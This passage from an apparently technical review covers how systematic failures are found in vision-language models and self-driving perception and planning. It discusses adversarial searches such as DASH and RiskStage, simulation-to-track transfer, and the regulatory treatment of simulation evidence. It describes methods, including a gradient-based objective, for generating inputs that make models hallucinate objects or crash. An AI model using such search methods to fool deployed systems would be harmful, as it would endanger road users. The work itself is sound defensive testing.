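The main danger is a false alarm. If the generator draws a real snowplow when asked for an orange minivan in the snow, the method counts the classifier's correct answer as an error. As evidence against this, Metzen and colleagues note that the network ConvNeXt-B called only 1 percent of the generated minivans snowplows, compared with 25 percent for the older VGG16. They then selected 16 real photographs that fit the description. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B labelled six. This supports the diagnosis,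 but it also shows that the generated pictures made ConvNeXt-B look far more robust than it was. With only 16 photographs, the true rates remain very uncertain.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, search among real photographs from the start. They look for images in which a vision-language model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a dining table in this image?" although there is none. One version has a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead the model. The other adjusts the input of an image generator to minimise

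−log P("yes") − log(1 − P(object))

The first probability comes from the vision-language model and the second from a separate object detector. The result is low only if the model reports the object and the detector doesn't. This version uses the model's gradients, so it isn't a black-box search.

DASH uses each description or generated image to search a collection of billions of web images. For every photograph that fools the model, it retrieves 50 similar ones, leaving out near-duplicates, and tests whether they fool the model too. It then sorts those that do into clusters. For three models and 380 kinds of object, this produced more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some errors have an obvious cause, such as when the model PaliGemma reports a water cannon in pictures of fireboats. Others are harder to foresee, such as when it reports a leopard in pictures of beads, possibly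 because "leopard beads" exist.

Retrieving similar photographs guards against isolated errors, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The clusters contain only images the model got wrong, so a cluster of 50 images could come from a group in which the model is usually right. The zebra problem therefore remains until someone tests a fresh sample of each group.

Augustin and colleagues checked whether the errors were real. They looked at ten images for each kind of object and found that 5.2 percent did contain the object and 7.8 percent were ambiguous. In POPE, an established benchmark with human labels, 25.5 percent of PaliGemma's supposed errors of this kind were correct answers. The wording of the question also affected PaliGemma's answers. Across 11 versions, it still answered "yes" to 71.6 percent of the images on average, but to only 31 percent when the question resembled one from its training.

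Many of the errors also occurred in models outside the search. The share of images that fooled these models ranged from 11 percent for Llama 3.2-VL to 60 percent for a model built on CLIP. Augustin and colleagues say DASH can't find every systematic error, partly because some kinds of image are too rare on the web to form a cluster.

Even a correct group is useful only if people interpret it correctly. Engineers usually look at the images in a group and guess what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) studied how people interpret such groups, which it calls "slices". People could often find a description that fitted most of the images in a slice, but the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fitted the description. Different people also formed different hypotheses from the same slice. The description is therefore a guess that needs testing, and counting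 how many images fit it doesn't show that the method works.

### Repairing a model with the failures found

The usual repair is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on examples of its failures. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images that DASH had found, along with images that did contain the object. Accuracy rose from 56.4 to 68.0 percent on their own benchmark of difficult cases, which shares no images with the training set. Always giving the same answer on this benchmark would score 50 percent. Performance fell slightly elsewhere, for example from 87.2 to 86.4 percent on POPE and from 70.4 to 69.5 percent on general questions about images.

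Driving failures are harder to repair because a training example needs a safe response as well as a failure. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds such examples from nuScenes recordings. It reconstructs the scene in 3D and inserts a vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle drove as recorded. It keeps the scene only if it finds a manoeuvre that avoids the crash, then renders new camera images and adds a safe path for the planner to imitate. The inserted vehicle responds to the recording, not the planner, so every planner receives the same scenes regardless of its weaknesses.

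Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three camera-based planners, UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive, with different shares of adversarial data. The planners given no adversarial data still trained on images of the original scenes from the same renderer. This control separates the effect of the adversarial data from the effect of further training.

In open-loop tests, the adversarial data helped all three planners. Compared with the control, the full share lowered the collision rate in adversarial scenes from 19.3 to 16.9 percent for UniAD, from 21.4 to 19.5 percent for VAD and from 19.1 to 16.7 percent for DiffusionDrive. Most of the adversarial failures therefore remained after the repair. Collision rates in the original scenes also fell slightly. The planners generally improved on scenes from two other generators too, so they had not merely adapted to RiskStage's scenes.

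The closed-loop results followed a different pattern. The table shows the HD-Score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a score for safe and comfortable driving.

| Planner | Before fine-tuning | 0% adversarial | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.288 | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
| VAD | 0.214 | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
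| DiffusionDrive | 0.278 | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

Every planner did best when 25 or 50 percent of its training scenes were adversarial, and UniAD did worse with 75 or 100 percent than with none. The tests contain ordinary traffic, where a planner trained mostly on emergencies may become too cautious or erratic. The percentages slightly overstate the share of adversarial scenes, because only 549 of the 700 training scenes had an adversarial version and ordinary scenes were used for the rest, even at 100 percent.

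However, the evidence for a best share is weak. The scores are averages over ten scenarios, with one training run per mixture. A single scenario that changes from complete failure to perfect driving moves the average by 0.1, more than UniAD's best gain of 0.082 over the control. That gain came from UniAD completing more of the route, while its score for safe and comfortable driving fell from 0.649 to 0.611.

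In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) used a similar method but tested the result in many more closed-loop runs. They also turned ordinary nuScenes recordings into near-collisions, each with a path that avoids the collision by steering or braking. They fine-tuned UniAD and another planner, SparseDrive, on 100 of these scenes and 100 real ones. They then ran each planner 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that uses a different renderer. The table gives the collision rates in percent.

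| Planner | Head-on | Stationary vehicle | From the side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, fine-tuned | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, more manoeuvres but no fine-tuning | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.0 |
| SparseDrive, more manoeuvres and fine-tuning | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

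Fine-tuning almost halved SparseDrive's collision rate but lowered UniAD's by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The open-loop results had been the opposite. In 20 new dangerous scenes, the average distance between the planned position after three seconds and the reference path fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres for UniAD but rose from 2.0 to 2.4 for SparseDrive. Learning to copy a safe path from a recorded position evidently doesn't ensure that a planner stays safe when each decision changes the next situation.

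Theocharous and colleagues suspect that the planners' designs explain the difference. SparseDrive chooses from a fixed set of typical paths, and the researchers added nine evasive ones to the original 18. UniAD has no such set and had to learn the new behaviour through its weights alone. The extra paths helped only after SparseDrive had trained with them. The researchers didn't test whether UniAD would benefit from a similar change.

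Two choices make SparseDrive's result harder to interpret. Its closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five rounds of training, and the researchers report the version from that round. If they used NeuroNCAP to choose it, 28.2 percent is somewhat optimistic. They also didn't train a control on ordinary scenes alone. This matters because in RiskStage's control, further training without adversarial data raised UniAD's HD-Score by 0.043 and lowered VAD's by 0.029. Neither problem is likely to account for a drop of 24.5 points, but the repair made SparseDrive perform worse on ordinary nuScenes recordings. Its average error after three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.23 to 0.34 percent.

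## Whether failures found in simulation occur and matter on the road

Theocharous and colleagues measured their repair in a simulator, and most of the failure rates from these searches also come from simulators. A simulated failure can mislead an engineer because it may never happen with a real camera on a real road, or may happen without affecting how the vehicle drives.

### From rendered objects to photographs

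A real car has more detail than any 3D model, so a failure found in simulation matters on the road only if it still occurs when the object is more detailed. In the transfer tests between 3D models, BBGAN's camera and light settings did worse than random ones when moved from a less detailed model to a more detailed one. Failures with a pole in front of the object carried over between motorbike models, probably because a pole hides part of the object whatever its surface looks like, but they hardly carried over between car models.

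Hamdi and colleagues also tested their simulated failures on physical toys. They photographed a toy motorbike with a mobile phone under an office spotlight, positioning the phone and spotlight to match BBGAN's scenes. YOLOv3 missed the toy in 21 percent of these photographs, compared with 4.3 percent of photographs from random positions. For a toy car, they show a photograph that received the same wrong label as the matching rendered image, but they give no rate.

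The paper doesn't give the number of photographs, so the five-to-one ratio may be weak evidence. The 21 percent could come from three misses in 14 photographs, and the 4.3 percent from one miss in 23. With samples that small, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the viewpoint made no difference. It is also unclear which of the three motorbike models supplied the views. BBGAN's rate in simulation was above 90 percent on two of them and 16.8 percent on the third, so 21 percent on photographs could be a steep fall from simulation or no fall at all.

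Photographs of a toy on a desk can show that a failure doesn't depend entirely on the rendering software, because the lens, image sensor and reflections are real. The toy's odd appearance affects the random photographs as much as the chosen ones, so the two sets can still be compared. But a detector may use the surroundings to recognise an object, and the toy is on a desk rather than in a street. The photographs also can't show how often a vehicle's camera would capture a real motorbike from the bad angles.

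Many of the failures BBGAN found probably seldom occur on the road. The detector did worst when the camera looked down on an object from the front or rear. A camera 1.5 metres above the road looks down only about 4 degrees to see the middle of a car 10 metres ahead, and one in a truck's cab at 2.75 metres looks down about 11 degrees. Steep views matter for drones and traffic cameras. To test a car's detector, a tester would have to limit the search to the angles the car's camera can have and measure the failure rate at those angles.

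### Repeating simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated failures with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that finds obstacles with lidar. The team built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates in the road and walks on. The tests vary when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate.

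A test counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so at that distance the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead is about 40 centimetres from the bumper. The software drew 1,294 tests at random, and 2 percent of them were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track: two unsafe ones (F), three safe ones close to unsafe ones (M), and two safe ones surrounded by other safe ones (S). A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

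| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs | Smallest distance on the track, by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2 | 2.06 to 6.19 m |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 3 | 1.58 to 3.24 m |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 0 | 7.20 to 7.89 m |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 0 | 3.40 to 14.38 m |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1 | 1.94 to 6.36 m |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 0 | 2.79 to 8.50 m |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 0 | 6.36 to 9.00 m |

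Five of the eight track runs of tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of tests that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track. The simulation results were therefore a sign of real danger. If the two groups had been equally dangerous, a split this uneven would have had a probability of less than 1 percent, although the eight runs repeat only two tests and are not fully independent.

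The simulated distance was a poor predictor of how safe a particular test would be. M3 had a wider margin in simulation than S1, yet it produced the only unsafe run among the tests that were safe in simulation. One run of S1 came within 29 centimetres of the limit. Fourteen safe runs out of 15 is a good result for choosing tests but weak evidence of safety, because it is compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs as high as 28 percent.

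These failures may also have been easier to confirm than those found by an adversary would be. Fremont and colleagues took both failures from the main cluster of unsafe tests, where a small error in staging leads to another unsafe test. They left out unsafe tests in which the pedestrian started late, because the equipment made those hard to stage. An adversary that looks for the lowest score can end up at an isolated failure, which could disappear if the pedestrian starts a fraction of a second late.

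### Why the track and the simulation differed

Some of the differences came from how the tests were staged. The platform couldn't start automatically at a set time, so a person started it by hand when a countdown ended. Satellite positioning errors could also put the car in a slightly different starting place. Others came from the simulator, which produced fewer lidar points than the real sensor and may have modelled the road's slope badly. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which changed its timing.

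To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position records, worked out what the pedestrian had actually done, and simulated each run five times with the pedestrian behaving the same way. They then compared pairs of the car's paths by the largest deviation at any point, in metres or seconds, and by roughly the average deviation.

| | Track against simulation | Simulation against simulation |
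|---|---|---|
| Worst deviation | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Average deviation | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Even when the simulation used the pedestrian's real movements, the simulated car was about a metre off on average and much further off at the worst moment. It also turned more sharply than the real car. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulation was good enough to produce similar behaviour but not to support guarantees about the real car.

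The differences between identical simulations, shown in the second column, matter just as much for an adversary. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so these differences must come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. A tester who runs each condition once can't tell a repeatable failure from an unlucky run. Repeating the adversary's best finds in simulation takes little effort, and Fremont and colleagues expect tests with little variation to be easier to reproduce on the track.

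Track testing takes too much time and labor to try everything. About eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario and another half day to complete around 25 runs. If five in eight proposed failures turn out to be real, a search that supplies the tests is well worth using. Random tests would have produced an unsafe run about once in 50 attempts in simulation, which is once in two days at the track's pace.

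### Simulators built from recordings and learned models

Newer simulators reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D and render it again with a changed camera position or an added vehicle, as Xie and colleagues did for their adversarial scenes. The images look like the real street because they come from it, but the recording contains only what the cameras saw along one route. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reports that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the original.

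This is a problem for an adversary, which is meant to search beyond what the vehicle has already met. Hashimoto and colleagues' planners, for example, drove worse on images recomputed for a camera one metre higher. Faults in those images could explain part of the drop in performance, and the planner trained on many viewpoints may have held up partly because it had learned to ignore them.

The Waymo World Model is a learned simulator that generates camera images and lidar data without needing a recording of the exact view. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, partly by typing instructions. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where reconstructions from recorded drives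 fail, but it supports this only with sample videos, not measurements.

Engineers can check the realism of simulated lidar data for an ordinary junction by comparing it with a real scan, but they can't do this for a scene that no vehicle has ever recorded, such as one with an elephant.

Where real data exist, a simulation should be tested by checking whether the detector makes the same mistakes on each real scene and its simulated copy, not just by looking at the images. Suppose the detector misses an object in 50 of 1,000 real images and in 50 of the 1,000 simulated copies. If only 10 of the missed scenes are the same, the failure rates match, but 40 of the simulated failures are false and 40 real failures don't appear in the simulation. Real failures have been missed in practice, as when ConvNeXt-B looked far more robust on Metzen and colleagues' generated minivans than on the real photographs.

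False failures are more of a problem with an adversary than with random testing. Suppose the detector really fails in 1 percent of conditions and rendering faults cause it to fail in another 1 percent. Half of the failures in a random sample are then real. An adversary that settles on whichever region has the lowest score may return only real failures or only false ones, and its fooling rate will be close to 100 percent in both cases. The tester therefore has to check a few examples from each group of failures against reality, because checking one group doesn't show whether the failures in the others are real.

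### How a vehicle absorbs or magnifies a perception error

A detector can miss a real object without any effect on the vehicle. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, a 2024 paper on tracing crashes to their causes, notes that this is common, for instance when the object is still far away or when the tracker keeps track of it through the missed frames. A car that needs 26 metres to stop can still stop in time if its detector misses a pedestrian at 80 metres but finds them at 50.

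Tracking works well against errors that come and go. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of images, independently each time, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in 10 billion. But if low sun raises the miss rate to 90 percent for as long as the car faces it, that chance rises to 35 percent. Tracking is therefore least able to compensate for systematic failures, which are the kind a diagnosis looks for. BBGAN's detector tests used single images, so they can't show how long a failure would last as the car approached the object.

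Combining sensors has a similar weakness. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if 5 percent of each sensor's misses occur when a downpour makes both miss the same pedestrian, they fail together at least once in 20,000. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this as a reason for adding radar, which can detect objects through heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures the cameras. To find these joint failures, an adversary would have to change the weather for all the sensors at once, rather than attack one camera.

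Small perception errors can also have large effects. If a tracker receives positions 0.1 seconds apart and one is wrong by 30 centimetres, the calculated speed is wrong by 3 metres per second, or about 11 kilometres per hour. Smoothing over several readings reduces the error but makes the tracker slower to notice real braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) draws on earlier work to argue that perception accuracy alone can't predict safety, because small errors can cause disproportionately large control failures in closed loop. Its simulations feed perception errors directly to the controllers without having to reproduce the physical cause of each error.

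Missing an object altogether is usually the worst case. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the vehicle may then not respond at all and collide at full speed. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs on the GoMentum track to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking them. They attributed one run to prediction, because Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and one to perception, because Apollo didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The run with the perception failure was the one that ended in a collision.

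Simulated failures are also harder to confirm because their causes can differ. Two runs of test F1 were unsafe, one because of perception and the other because of planning. An engineer who saw only the distances would conclude that the track runs had confirmed the same failure twice, and might repair the wrong component. This mistake is hard to avoid because, as the 2024 paper on crash causes explains, errors in many different components can produce exactly the same crash.

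### When perception failures dominate the risk

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models hazards at intersections. The failure rate that mattered most in the model was that of the driving policy after a correct and timely detection. Changing the other parameters, including how badly the policy copes with a missed hazard, had a negligible effect, which seems to make perception less important.

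The reason becomes clear in a simplified version. If m is the chance that perception fails on a hazard, a is the chance of an accident when it works and b is the chance when it fails, then

chance of an accident = (1 − m) × a + m × b

Suppose a is one in a million, the lower of two values in the study, and b is 10 percent. If perception fails once in a million hazards, the second term is a tenth of the first, and improving the detector would hardly improve safety. If perception fails once in 1,000 hazards, the second term is 100 times the first.

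The conclusion therefore holds for a system whose perception failures are very rare. An adversary looks for conditions in which m is close to 1. These conditions matter to overall safety if they occur often enough to raise the average of m, so the tester needs to know how often they occur on the road, as well as have proof that they exist.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the planner

A tester who can't run a complete vehicle can still weigh detection errors by their consequences. A planner-centred metric runs the same planner on the true objects and on the detected ones, then measures how much the plan changes. If the planner assigns a probability to each possible manoeuvre, one way to measure the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

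sum over manoeuvres of p × log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of a manoeuvre when the planner receives the true objects, and q is its probability when the planner receives the detected ones. Suppose the planner, given the true objects, would brake with probability 0.9 and drive on with probability 0.1. If the detector misses a parked car on a side street and the probabilities stay the same, the error scores 0. If it misses a pedestrian in front of the car and the two probabilities swap, the error scores 1.76. A conventional metric could count each error as one missed object.

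*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) found that people without special training agreed with a planner-centric metric significantly more often than with existing detection metrics. An adversary could use this kind of metric in place of the detector's confidence, so that it searches for missed objects that change the plan and ignores those that don't matter.

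When perception errors are scored by how much they change the driving plan, the score depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that the same detections can score differently with another planner, so testers should compare only scores from the same planner and check it thoroughly beforehand. With a planner that ignores pedestrians, a missed pedestrian would score 0. A high score also doesn't establish harm, since braking for an object that doesn't exist and driving towards one that does can both score highly. Unlike in closed-loop testing, neither the planner nor the surrounding traffic can recover from the error.

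### How developers look for failures

Waymo has published the most detailed first-hand account of automated failure-finding in a working service. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems: the Driver, which controls the car; the Simulator; and the Critic, which judges the driving. They work together in a loop:

1. The Critic searches the records of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
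2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same situations and trains the Driver on it.
3. The Simulator tests the changed Driver, and the Critic checks whether the fix worked.
4. Waymo releases the new version if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

According to Waymo, by August 2026 the Critic was examining millions of road miles a week, along with tens of billions in simulation. It looks for unsafe or illegal driving and for uncomfortable braking.

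Unlike an adversary, Waymo's Critic evaluates episodes without choosing their conditions. When it works on road records, the failures it finds have already happened on the road, but it can flag only situations that the fleet has encountered. Other situations have to come from simulation, and Waymo's accounts mention no program that is rewarded for making the Driver fail. Warner and colleagues' tests of a self-driving truck's planner are closer to the adversaries in research papers.

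Waymo warns that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Waymo's design reduces this risk only partly, because the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. If that model hasn't learned to recognise some object, the Driver may hit it, the Simulator may not generate it and the Critic may not flag the collision. An adversary derived from a different model, or a simple check such as a collision sensor, wouldn't share this weakness.

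The car also has a separate validation layer, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can stop a dangerous one. Such a layer can catch planning errors like Apollo's. It may not catch a missed pedestrian, because some of the signals it uses come from the same model that interprets the sensor data, so an object missing from that model's output could also be missing from the check.

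Waymo, which also tests extensively in simulation, maintains that nothing can replace driving without a person in the car, because full autonomy reveals situations that simulations might miss or human supervisors might correct without noticing. The company benefits from this claim, since few competitors have comparable mileage, but the track results from GoMentum suggest the same.

### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

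The vehicle standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must combine evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

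The rules set few fixed tests. In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and monitoring after release than on pass or fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, carries the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits.

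The European Union had set out more detailed principles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The 2022 text judges a simulation by five properties:

- capability: what it can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
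- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the system and its operating conditions

The regulation requires the manufacturer to store every version of the tools that produced data for certification and to be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. An authority can then reproduce a particular failure from a search that ran thousands of tests. The regulation also treats missed detections and conditions such as glare from a low sun as safety matters even when no component is faulty, which covers most of the failures that a perception adversary finds.

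The assessment produces an "envelope" within which the tool may support approval. This limit particularly affects adversaries because they tend to push parameters towards the ends of their ranges, where the developer has the least real data. Suppose a manufacturer has compared its simulator with reality for rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour, and the adversary finds a failure at 40. That is a good reason to test the car in heavier rain. But if the adversary finds no failure at 40, the manufacturer can't use the result as evidence that the car is safe in such rain.

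Finding faults and proving safety also place different demands on a simulator. An engineer looking for faults can accept three false alarms in eight, as on the GoMentum track, because checking each one takes only 10 to 15 minutes once the equipment is in place. An approval authority has to worry about failures that never appear in simulation. Fremont and colleagues found one unsafe run among 15 that were supposed to be safe, a rate far too high for a car on public roads. The new UN rules therefore require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform after release, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data for later inspection.
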